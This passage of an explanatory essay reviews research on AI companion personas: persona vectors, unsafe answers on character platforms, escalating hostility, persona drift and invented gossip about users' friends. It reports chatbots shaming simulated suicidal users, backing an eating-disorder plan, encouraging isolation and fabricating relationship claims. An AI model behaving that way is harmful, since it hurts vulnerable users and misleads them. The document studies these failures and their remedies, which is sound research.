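More recent work looks at what a persona changes inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these numbers that tracks a trait such as rudeness. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted a method from earlier work by Chen and colleagues to find one:

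1. They give the model a description of a character with the trait, then one of a character with the opposite trait, and have it write answers for both. To get an evil character, for example, they describe a man called Alex who intends to cause harm.
2. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and clearly show the intended trait.
3. They average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other.

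In symbols, the vector is **v** = **h̄**⁺ − **h̄**⁻, where **h̄**⁺ is the average for answers with the trait and **h̄**⁻ the average for answers with its opposite. To check that the vector does something, the researchers add it to the activations while the model answers unrelated, neutral questions:

**h** ← **h** + *c* · *μ* · **v** / ‖**v**‖

Here *μ* is the typical size of the activations in that layer and *c* sets the strength of the push. If the answers become ruder, the vector affects rudeness to some degree.

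The team tested four traits, including "impolite", meaning a rude or hostile tone. They used OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developer published snapshots from throughout its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early snapshots still worked on the finished chat model. Later training weakened the traits but didn't remove them. Impoliteness fell when the model learned to imitate sample conversations, probably because the samples were polite. Evil and sycophancy fell only at the next stage, when the model learned which of two answers people prefer. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

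A polite chat model can therefore still produce hostility, and persona text is one way to bring it out. The link is quite direct, since the researchers found the vectors by comparing descriptions of nasty and nice characters. When Daniel's author writes "sarcastic", she is probably shifting the activations in a similar way, but less strongly.

The traits also developed at different speeds. Evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is simple and common online, while jokes take more skill. If so, a companion that runs on a small model might be malicious without being witty when a user asks for sarcasm. They didn't test sarcasm, though, and large models are probably better at it.

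It's also unclear how well these vectors separate candour from contempt. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies the same method to writing and marking short answers, and its instruction for the impolite trait is to be "direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy". Many people want a friend like that. If bluntness and contempt lie in similar directions inside a model, a user who asks for bluntness may also get some contempt. Traits can also add up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes experiments that combined vectors for several personality traits by simple arithmetic. If a persona is described as both sarcastic and possessive, each word might therefore shift the model's behaviour.

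### What deployed characters do

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 services, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, where people chat with characters that other users have published. They tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others on each service, asking each character 50 questions, each in a new chat. The questions came from a set of 5,000 designed to elicit unsafe answers in 16 categories, from toxic content to fraud. A judge model rated 65.1% of the characters' answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% on average for ten general-purpose models.

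The researchers compared how often each character gave unsafe answers with the average for its platform. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters gave them about 13 percentage points more often than average, and humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones about 10 points less often. Enemies of the user gave them 8 points more often than average, characters who disliked the user 5 points more often, and friends 4 points less often.

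The platform mattered more than the character's personality. If the typical diplomatic character is 10 percentage points below the 65% average, it still gives unsafe answers about 55% of the time, three times the rate of the general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues suspect that many platforms retrain their models to stay in character and allow less restricted dialogue, and that this weakens other safeguards. They couldn't inspect the models to check, but characters allowed to produce adult content scored worse on every platform that had them, and the difference was statistically significant on five.

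The study also supports the idea that a model infers a whole character from a single adjective. An abrasive personality was one of the best predictors of unsafe answers about illegal activities, a subject unrelated to manners. This is only a correlation, and people who write abrasive characters may also tend to give them criminal pasts. Most of the study's 16 categories don't concern hostility towards the user. The most relevant finding is that toxic content in answers to questions about other subjects made up more than twice as large a share on the character platforms as among the general-purpose models.

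A newer study comes closer to isolating the effect of the persona because it kept the model the same. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested three Character.AI characters, Bully Cheerleader, Best Friend and Therapist, on the platform's default model. Another model played users in a suicidal crisis, and a judge model counted several kinds of harmful behaviour over 20 turns. When the simulated users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the Bully shamed them an average of 4.60 times per conversation, compared with 0.95 for the Therapist and 0.02 for the Friend. But the Friend was far from safe, since all the other kinds of harm together came to about ten instances per conversation for both it and the Bully.

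The Therapist's score is the most worrying for ordinary users, because they wouldn't expect contempt from a character with that name. When a simulated middle-aged man described himself as a burden, it scoffed and replied, "I just call out bullshit." Liao and colleagues don't report the character's definition, so its creator may have asked for a blunt style, but someone expecting a therapist wouldn't know that. The conversations were extreme, so the counts don't show how often any of the three characters would shame a user who was just having a bad day.

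### Aggression that nobody asked for

Persona text often includes details other than temperament, such as age, income or ethnicity, which can introduce stereotypes. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied "race-coded" companions, whose prompts state a race but don't ask for stereotypical behaviour. They created 300 personas by combining five racial groups, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands. Three models each answered two psychological questionnaires in character, three times per persona, giving 5,400 completed questionnaires.

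The Buss-Perry Aggression Questionnaire contains statements such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me". Scores run from 29 to 145. The table compares the scores of male personas with those of White men of the same age and income.

| Persona | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous man | +32.5 | +10.3 | No clear difference |
| Hispanic man | +24.6 | +9.5 | No clear difference |
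| Black man | +21.3 | +7.7 | No clear difference |
| Asian man | +9.2 | No clear difference | −10.3 |

Ministral's gaps are so large partly because its White personas were unusually mild, averaging about 76 points, compared with 94 for Qwen's and 97 for GPT-5-nano's. On the other questionnaire, which measures submissiveness, Asian men scored higher than White men in all three models. Income affected aggression more consistently than race did. Low-income personas scored between 8 and 13 points higher on aggression than middle-income ones in every model, including GPT-5-nano. If the user who created Daniel mentioned that he was short of money, he might be more quarrelsome.

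She might not notice any difference, however. The researchers measured how the models filled in a form, and a character who admits to getting into arguments could still be sweet to his girlfriend. They also interviewed 12 people who use AI companions. Some expected a race-coded companion to fit stereotypes, and their reactions were mixed when it didn't. So a trait might offend one user, while another would be disappointed if it were absent.

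### When the companion is too nice

In the field study *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built ChatLab, a website where users write a persona and talk to it through one of OpenAI's GPT models. Over seven to ten days, 22 people in mainland China with moderate or high levels of loneliness created 118 personas and exchanged 1,541 rounds of conversation with them, each consisting of one message and one reply.

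Most of the example personas are kind or wise, such as a beloved dog, an old school friend or the philosopher Heidegger. But some participants wanted someone unpleasant. One recreated a roommate after an argument and asked for him to be "particularly argumentative and disrespectful". Another created an "irritable" adviser who didn't understand students, and a third wanted an imitation of their crush that used offensive expressions. The replies from these personas often seemed "too neutral and calm". The adviser's creator complained that the chatbot wasn't very good at "playing bad".

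One woman from a family that favoured boys played a spoiled son and had the chatbot play a mother who sacrificed her daughters for him, to find out what that kind of love felt like. The mother character insisted on being fair to the daughters too, which wasn't what the woman had asked for, though she found some comfort in it.

These are impressions from interviews, and Zheng and colleagues didn't score the replies for hostility. The participants were also hard to satisfy, because some were comparing the chatbot with a real person whose temper they knew well.

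Theodore, Vera's "possessive" Claude companion, is another example of a harsh adjective with a gentle result. He told Tait that Vera was "brave in ways she doesn't recognise as bravery". Vera has a husband, whom a possessive boyfriend in a novel might resent. However, Theodore was answering a journalist's questions, which Vera had passed on, and that may have made his answers gentler.

The 2023 toxicity experiment and ChatLab both used OpenAI models, so a difference between companies can't explain why one produced hostile replies and the other polite ones. Part of the reason is that requesting an insult about a country is a different task from talking with a lonely person who is upset about an argument.

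The model's starting point probably matters as well. Suppose that a given persona multiplies the odds of a hostile reply by a fixed amount, *m*:

odds of hostility with the persona = *m* × odds of hostility without it

If *m* is 50, the persona description raises the share of replies that insult users from 0.01% to about 0.5% on one model, and from 1% to about 34% on another. The same description would make Daniel bland on the first model and vicious on the second. Real personas won't have the same *m* on every model, but the example shows how both kinds of complaint can be justified.

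The work on OLMo-3 suggests that safety training lowers a model's baseline aggression, and retraining for uninhibited role-play probably raises it again. The choice of model also matters, since Ministral and GPT-5-nano had very different aggression scores when given the same persona. If Daniel seems too mild, his author may add stronger words such as "cruel" to his description, and those words will have a stronger effect if the company then switches to a less restrained model.

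### Whether companions should be allowed to be harsh

The ChatLab participants had sensible reasons for wanting unpleasant characters. The roommate and adviser characters let people confront someone with whom they had an unresolved argument, without real-life consequences. Others wanted candour, which is understandable given that some companions take the user's side in every quarrel. One told the chatbot to speak without restrictions because "I just want to hear the truth", and another told it not to bother with comforting words.

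Fiction is the other main reason. Wei and colleagues accept that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth, and say they don't want to eliminate all unsafe conversations. Many users evidently agree, since the most popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, though the difference was statistically significant on only eight.

There is much less evidence that harsh personas help people. Zheng and colleagues point to research on therapeutic role-play and on writing about painful experiences, but they didn't set out to test whether ChatLab helped anyone. Because the unpleasant characters tended to be mild, the study can't show whether a convincing bully would have been useful or just upsetting.

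The main objection to harsh personas is that a user who agrees to a character hasn't agreed to every insult it might produce. A student who creates an irritable adviser, for example, has accepted some impatience about her thesis, but not remarks about her weight or her dead father. Research supports this objection, because a persona brings traits its author didn't write. Wei and colleagues warn that a creator who wants a character to be unsafe in one respect may accidentally make it unsafe in others.

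Users may also stop wanting the hostility they once agreed to. Someone might set up a bullying persona for fun and open the app months later in despair. Simulated conversations in the study by Liao and colleagues suggest that the persona may well keep shaming them.

People also need to know what they are agreeing to. The woman with the book character didn't, and most characters on the platforms Wei and colleagues studied don't show users their full definition. Some titles do warn users, such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully" on Character.AI. Juneja and Lomidze mention both in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), and avoided such characters in their own tests because they might inflate the rate of harm. Anyone who opens "Alice the Bully" can expect insults, but can't tell from the title what they will be about or when they will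 stop.

The problem with this objection is that limits make a character less realistic. A student learns little from an adviser who makes only the criticisms she approved in advance, because much of the value of a rehearsal comes from not knowing what he will say next. The objection is therefore a better argument for limiting the subject and timing of insults than for limiting their severity. She can set no limit on how rude the adviser is about her thesis, but still keep her family out of it and stop the scene whenever she wants.

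Banning harsh personas would be simpler, but it would take them away from people who use them sensibly and prevent less harm than one might expect. Apart from the shaming, the Friend persona was about as harmful as the Bully to simulated users with suicidal thoughts.

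## How hostility grows over a conversation

A persona affects how likely a hostile reply is at the start of a conversation, and the conversation then changes that likelihood because the software includes each reply in the model's next prompt. If Daniel, a boyfriend persona, calls the user pathetic, the insult stays in his prompts, perhaps for hours, until the software drops it to save room. Until then, the model is continuing a conversation in which Daniel has already shown contempt.

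The three made-up types of boyfriend from the previous section illustrate how much one insult can matter. Suppose the weight of each type changes according to how well that type explains the latest reply:

*p*(*k* | insult) = *p*(*k*) × *p*(insult | *k*) / *p*(insult)

An affectionate tease rarely insults anyone, so an insult shifts most of the weight to the other two.

| Type of character | Weight at the start | After one accusation or insult | After one reply without any |
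|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate tease | 80% | 8% | 88% |
| Jealous partner | 15% | 61% | 10% |
| Contemptuous bully | 5% | 31% | 2% |
| **Chance that the next reply contains an accusation or insult** | **about 10%** | **about 43%** | **about 6%** |

One bad reply more than quadruples the risk, and one good reply cuts it by about a third. This rule describes real models only loosely, but it explains why two conversations with the same Daniel can go in opposite directions after one of them happens to get a bad reply.

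Hostility can also build for reasons that have little to do with chance. In mirroring, the model matches the user's tone, so it answers anger with anger, or agrees when the user calls herself useless. The model may also continue a quarrel from earlier in the conversation, even if the user's latest message is calm. Even without an angry user or a quarrel, hostility can develop through persona drift, a gradual change in the chatbot's character away from what the user configured or the company trained.

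### Copying what is already there

The best experiments on this feedback loop involve mistakes rather than insults. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its own work on a long task. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Among models that answer without reasoning first, larger ones were no better at resisting this effect.

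*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports something similar for multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they often repeated a mistake from earlier in the conversation, and they became more susceptible as the mistakes accumulated. The researchers picked the mistakes at random, so the models copied even answers they were unlikely to give unprompted. By analogy, a companion could keep up an insulting tone after one insult that was out of character.

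An apology may not fix this. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases where a model had correctly judged an earlier attempt at a number puzzle to be wrong. Some models partly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than if it had never seen the attempt. If Daniel apologizes, both the insult and the apology remain in his prompt. Starting a new chat removes them, except for anything the software has saved as a memory. None of these experiments tested tone, though, and a model trained to be polite may drop an insult more easily than a wrong answer.

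### Mirroring the user

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. For each conversation, they compared the average toxicity of the user's messages with that of the chatbot's replies. The two were positively correlated on all five platforms, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Mirroring would produce this pattern, but so would a user and a chatbot writing a violent story together.

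*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied companion chatbots specifically, using over 30,000 screenshots of chats that people posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums such as r/CharacterAI, r/ChaiApp and r/Replika. A model that can read images transcribed the screenshots with about 90% accuracy. The excerpts were short, averaging 5.47 turns, where a turn is a single message bubble.

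The researchers then scored each turn for emotions such as anger and joy. Chatbots became angrier after angry messages, but they typically mirrored only a small part of the user's anger. When a user's anger score rose by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chatbot's next anger score rose by about 0.06. For joy, the same increase was followed by a rise of about 0.17. Chatbots also expressed less anger than users overall.

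To find harmful content, the team used OpenAI's moderation software, which scores each turn from 0 to 1 for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. They called the first turn to score above 0.5 a spike, and about 27% of the conversations had one. They then used GPT-4.1 to classify how chatbots responded when the spike came from the user. The chatbots played along with roughly 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent spikes and about 45% of the harassment spikes, and refused less than 10% of the time.

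These percentages are rough, because GPT-4.1's labels matched human judgement in only 61 of 100 sampled cases. "Playing along" is also a poor measure of hostility because it includes flirting, so a companion that flirts with a user who has just sworn at it counts towards the 45% even if it hasn't insulted anyone.

Mirrored self-criticism is harder to spot because it sounds kind. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze had a model play vulnerable users in 1,674 exchanges with Replika, set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. One simulated user with an eating disorder said they felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day. Replika praised them for "taking responsibility for today's slip-up" and promised to support the plan. Across all the exchanges, 90.9% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, and 15.2%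 were harmful, mostly because Replika agreed with something it should have questioned.

### Who starts it

Chu and colleagues conclude that users "overwhelmingly" start the harmful exchanges, but their counts support a weaker claim. The table shows the total number of first spikes they report for each side.

| Content | Users, turn 1 | Chatbots, turn 1 | Users, turns 1–4 | Chatbots, turns 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
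| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Sexual content | 674 | 383 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 164 | 70 |

Users clearly have more first spikes in the opening turn, but over four turns chatbots have more, for both harassment and violence. The description of the method doesn't make clear how the researchers counted first spikes. If they counted a chatbot's first spike even when the user had already had one, many of the chatbots' later spikes could be replies to provocation. If they counted only the first spike in each conversation, chatbots started more of the harassment than users did. As with the Replika screenshots, the data could also leave out an earlier insult.

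Even the weaker claim seems to conflict with the Replika study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the chatbot made many unprovoked insults. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Moderation software rates the wording of both sides' messages, regardless of the target. For example, one user told a chatbot that he had murdered its entire family, and it called him a monster. The software would score the user's message as violence, though the exchange was a game and the chatbot's reply hardly counts as abuse.

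Zhang and colleagues looked only for harm done by Replika, and they counted snubs such as "Nah, I'd rather not" as harm. That reply is hurtful, but moderation software would not flag anything in it.

People also use the forums differently. Many people on the Character.AI and Chai forums share extreme replies for fun, and humour was the most common theme in the comments on harmful chats. A chat in which someone goads the bot for a laugh will show the user starting the hostility, but someone whose Replika has just hurt them may post only the hurtful part. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that shared chats over-represent extreme exchanges.

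The chats with simulated users avoid this problem because nobody chose which ones to publish. Only 2.2% of the users' messages were hostile, and anger and annoyance each made up less than 1% of Replika's replies. This fits the idea that most hostility follows provocation. But these chats tested only one app with its usual personality, and a companion configured to be jealous could easily behave differently.

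### Carrying on a quarrel

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) used transcripts of five real arguments over parking. At each point, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the argument so far and asked for the most plausible next line from one of the people. They scored the results by counting insulting phrases, rude words and uses of "you", adjusted for length. On this scale, the single word "idiot" scores 3.

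ChatGPT's lines became ruder as the arguments went on, by roughly one point every 15 turns. Late in one dispute it wrote "you speccy little gobshite", and in another line it had a character threaten to scratch someone's car. It was still less rude than the real people overall, mainly because it swore less, but it used sarcasm and other indirect rudeness in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% of theirs.

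*ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) is a news report on a study in which ChatGPT wrote lines for angry strangers. The report makes this sound like a chatbot losing its temper with a user, but nobody had insulted ChatGPT. The human side of the transcript also got angrier over time, so the model may just have matched that anger. A companion's model is similarly writing lines for Daniel, and if the text so far is an argument between a couple, the most plausible next line is often another angry one.

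Quarrels don't always escalate. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of abusive language in Bangla, includes 3,110 disputes between models, each 16 turns long. Escalation averaged 1.04 out of 5, and only 0.48% of the disputes ended unresolved. The model cast as the aggressor made peace first in 87% of the disputes, and the model cast as the victim did so in 13%. A jealous boyfriend usually presents himself as the injured party, so a chatbot playing one might be slow to back down, although the study didn't test couples.

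### Drift and the assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how far a model has moved from its trained character, the helpful assistant. They told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers described in the previous section, both in these roles and when the model behaved as itself. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction, the assistant axis. A high value along this axis means the model is close to its usual self.

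In Llama, "sarcastic" and "petty" were among the traits least like the default assistant, so Daniel's persona text probably moves a model some way along the axis before the user types anything.

To see which conversations cause drift, the researchers had other models play users in chats of up to 15 turns, with no persona set. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them much further away. Messages that disclosed emotional pain or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or write in a particular voice had this effect, and people send companions many such messages.

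Where a reply fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on a slow build-up as the word "drift" suggests. That message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A change of subject can also reverse the drift. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who dealt in inside information, and it answered unethical questions. After several practical questions, its activations returned to the normal range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

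Models were more likely to answer harmful questions the further they were from the assistant persona, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The character also made a big difference. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

In the companion-like chats that Lu and colleagues describe, the models failed by expressing devotion rather than hostility. As one simulated user withdrew from other people, Qwen wrote "I will be with you forever". Llama expressed similar devotion to another and encouraged their wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues didn't measure insults. Their examples are good evidence that emotional conversations can weaken a model's usual caution, but not that they make it contemptuous.

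The researchers also tested a remedy, activation capping, which stops the value on the axis from falling too low:

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here **h** is the vector of activations in one layer, **v** is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 to bring it up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The researchers applied this to several neighbouring layers at once.

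The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get harmful answers. It cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability, including one for emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. When the researchers replayed the chat with the withdrawn user, the capped Qwen still offered comfort but suggested talking to other people.

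Capping would be awkward for a companion like Daniel. The researchers set the limit close to the assistant's typical position, so it would tend to pull every character towards a polite helper, including those whose users wanted a sharper tone. A company could perhaps base the limit on a character's own ordinary replies instead, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't test any frontier models or include real users.

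A configured persona can also drift back towards the model's default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one suspected cause is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that as a persona fades, the model returns to its baseline behaviour, which can make it safer. Personas faded faster when the user gave the model tasks than when the conversation was about the persona.

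As the persona fades over a long conversation, a harsh Daniel might become blander on a polite model, while a gentle Daniel could become harsher on a model that a company has retrained for uninhibited role-play.

### Two hundred replies

If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being hostile, as in the first section's example, 200 replies would contain two hostile ones on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real replies aren't independent, because they share a persona, a user and a growing history, and one hostile reply makes another more likely.

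Suppose 1% of all replies are still hostile, but the hostile ones come in runs. The table shows what happens over 200 replies if the chance of a hostile reply depends only on whether the previous reply was hostile.

| Chance that a hostile reply follows a hostile one | Chance of at least one in 200 | Average number, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 87% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 64% | 3.1 |
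| 80% | 34% | 5.9 |

With strong feedback, most users see no hostility in 200 replies, while the rest get about six hostile replies each, mostly one after another. Differences between users concentrate the harm further. If 5% of companions were hostile in a fifth of their replies and the others never were, the average would again be 1%. A company that reports only the average can't tell these situations apart.

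*CompanionSafe*, published in October 2026, is the newest multi-turn test of companion role-play. It had ten models play companions while another model played a user who pressed for a particular failure, such as control or verbal abuse. The share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven. Some of that rise occurs because seven replies offer more chances to fail than one.

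Of the seven-exchange conversations that failed, only 16.4% first did so in the first reply, or about 4.6% of all seven-exchange conversations. For conversations that had not yet failed, the published averages imply a risk of roughly 6% per reply in the second and third replies, just under 5% in the next two and 3% in the last two. The risk of a first failure therefore rose briefly before falling. It probably fell because conversations with the characters and topics most likely to cause trouble had already failed.

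These figures stop at the first failure, where the feedback loop would begin. To measure the loop, researchers could take conversations that contain one hostile reply, replace that reply with a friendly one in half of them, and compare what the model writes next.

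## Why companions invent claims about users' relationships

A jealous character eventually has to accuse someone of something, and a model playing one will often invent the details if the user hasn't provided any. The user can blame bad software if Daniel, the boyfriend persona, calls her pathetic, but if he says her flatmate Kate has been laughing at her behind her back, that could be true, and she still has to live with Kate.

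### What companions make up

Companions make up claims about several subjects, and some are much easier to disprove than others.

| Subject of the claim | What Daniel might say | What would show that it's false |
|---|---|---|
| The user's conduct | "You were with him last night" | Her own memory, or anyone who was with her |
| The motives of a partner, friend or relative | "Kate only asked you to move in for the rent" | Things Kate has done that don't fit, or a frank talk with her, though neither settles it |
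| The companion's own infidelity or past | "I slept with someone while you were away" | The fact that Daniel is software and has no private life |
| Shared history | "You promised me in Brighton that you'd stop seeing him" | A complete chat log, or the fact that she has never been to Brighton |
| Future relationships | "You'll meet the right person on Saturday" | Waiting until Saturday |

These tests can show that a claim is false, but to show that it's invented, someone has to search the prompt and the user's earlier messages and find no source for it.

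Claims about the user's own conduct are the least likely to mislead her, since she knows what she did. They can still wear her down, as the accusations of infidelity on Maoxiang showed. Daniel has no evidence to check, so his response to her denial depends on what a jealous boyfriend would plausibly say next.

Claims about motives are probably the most dangerous. Most people sometimes wonder what a friend really thinks of them, and almost anything Kate does will fit the claim that she only wants the rent. If the user asks her and she denies it, a suspicious user may think she would deny it even if it were true.

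Stories about the companion's own past, such as Replika's confessions of cheating, are a borderline case. They aren't strictly claims about the user's life, but they arise in the same way.

Some companions also claim that the relationship has affected them, for example by saying "talking to you has changed me". In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked claims like this for Lita, a companion they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita's software was meant to merge repeated observations and increase its confidence in them. But it compared texts by splitting them at spaces, which the Japanese entries didn't contain, so the merging never happened in two of the three memory layers. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations. They were less sceptical about whether it understood their interests, rating this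 at the middle of the scale, although the software had discarded 73.6% of its observations about them. Nine people are too few to show how users in general would react, but Ikeda and Ishikawa sensibly point out that people can judge a companion's claims about things they have seen for themselves, but not about records they can't access.

A user can start the invention of shared history herself. If she asks, "Do you remember what I told you about Kate's ex?" when she never told the chatbot anything about him, the model may play along. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, includes questions like this about believable conversations that never took place. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that chatbots can both introduce false memories and confirm the ones people bring to them. Only the user and the chatbot take part in their conversations, so no third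 person can tell her that they went differently.

### How Daniel comes to have an answer

One morning Kate leaves the flat without saying hello, and the user asks Daniel whether Kate has said anything about her. Daniel doesn't know, but several features of the situation make him more likely to invent gossip.

The persona implies knowledge that the model doesn't have. Suppose a user configures the companion as a boyfriend of two years who can't stand the user's flatmate. Such a boyfriend must have met her, spent evenings at the flat and had reasons for disliking her, but the user wrote none of this down. A model trained to continue text fills in the missing details, much as a novelist would when taking over the story.

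The question also invites an answer, because it assumes that Kate might have said something and that Daniel might have heard it. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) shows that the user's message can strongly affect how often a model invents claims about its own past. In a first test, simulated users leaned on the model for support, and it invented almost nothing. When users instead described something they had lived through and asked it to respond in kind, it made up a past for itself on about 40% of turns, with details such as pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. It did so on 22% of turns even with a plain assistant prompt, so a persona isn't necessary.

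The content of the claims then comes from stories about jealousy. A flatmate who was merely late for work doesn't advance a plot, so in fiction she has usually said something, and the boyfriend has usually found out. The user's own worry also makes such claims more likely. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a person with some degree of paranoia and another played a chatbot, with personas that ranged from paranoid to inquisitive. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 such conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation can't show how a real person would respond, but it does suggest that a model picks up suspicion from the messages it receives. A chatbot is therefore more likely to tell a user that Kate dislikes her if the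 user already fears it.

Finally, "I don't know" can seem out of character. If the instructions tell the model to remain Daniel at all times, it can't easily explain that it is a language model with no information about Kate. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-play research, reinforces this by defining "character hallucination" as behaviour that doesn't fit the assigned role. Under that definition, the truthful explanation would count as a hallucination, while Daniel's invented gossip about Kate would not.

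However, a character can admit ignorance without leaving the role. *Character-LLM* (2023) trained models on "protective scenes", in which someone keeps asking a character about things it couldn't know and the character responds with confusion. After training on a small set of these scenes, the models also professed ignorance when asked new questions of this type. Daniel could say, "No idea, ask her yourself", and still sound like a sarcastic boyfriend. In Chen's experiment, an instruction not to claim a past cut invented life stories from 39% of turns to 1%, while an unrelated rule had no such effect. Both projects concern what a character knows or remembers, so neither proves that the same methods would stop a companion from gossiping about a user's friends. But they suggest that a character can be convincing without inventing things.

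If Daniel answers with gossip, the user will probably ask what exactly Kate said. The model then has to invent Kate's words, an occasion and perhaps a witness, all consistent with the first claim. Each detail makes the story more convincing, and the phrasing gives the user no sign that it is invented. As Dohnány and colleagues point out, chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are accurate.

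### Why training rewards guessing

Models also make things up without any persona. The best-known explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when the model learns to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They prove that a model which is bad at sorting must also produce errors:

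error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

*V* is the number of valid answers to a question and *E* is the number of plausible wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny for a question about someone's birthday. *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text it learned from, and pretraining tends to make this small too. The sorting error is large for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, because the model can't work them out by reasoning. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

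This doesn't make errors inevitable. A model could avoid all false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would imitate the text poorly.

The second part explains why later training doesn't solve the problem. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know, and companies want high scores. Kalai and colleagues propose to deduct points for mistakes and tell the model how confident it has to be before it answers. If that threshold is *t* and the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

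expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A guess has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With a threshold of 90%, each mistake loses nine points. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on an ordinary test, which is better than nothing, but about −8.5 points under the new rule.

The first part of this account fits Daniel well. What Kate said this morning is not in the training text, so the model cannot tell true gossip from false. It also learned to imitate boyfriends in novels, who rarely say they don't know.

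The second part fits less well, because raters have no answer key for Kate's remarks. They can judge only whether a companion's reply is engaging and in character, and they probably prefer a juicy story to a noncommittal reply. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't help if nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues also want models to stop producing confident falsehoods "except when appropriate", for instance when a user asks for a story. That exception might cover Daniel, since the user asked for him.

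It is harder for the model to detect that a question put to a fictional boyfriend is about a real flatmate. None of the ten tests covers this, so a model could become much more reliable on factual questions and still invent claims about Kate.

### The soulmate at the beach

Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, had used ChatGPT to work on her scripts for about a year and a half. In spring 2025, she asked it how long they had been working together. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, it answered correctly but added that it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer. Small believes in past lives and wanted to hear more. Soon she was talking to the chatbot for ten hours a day or more, and it had named itself Solara.

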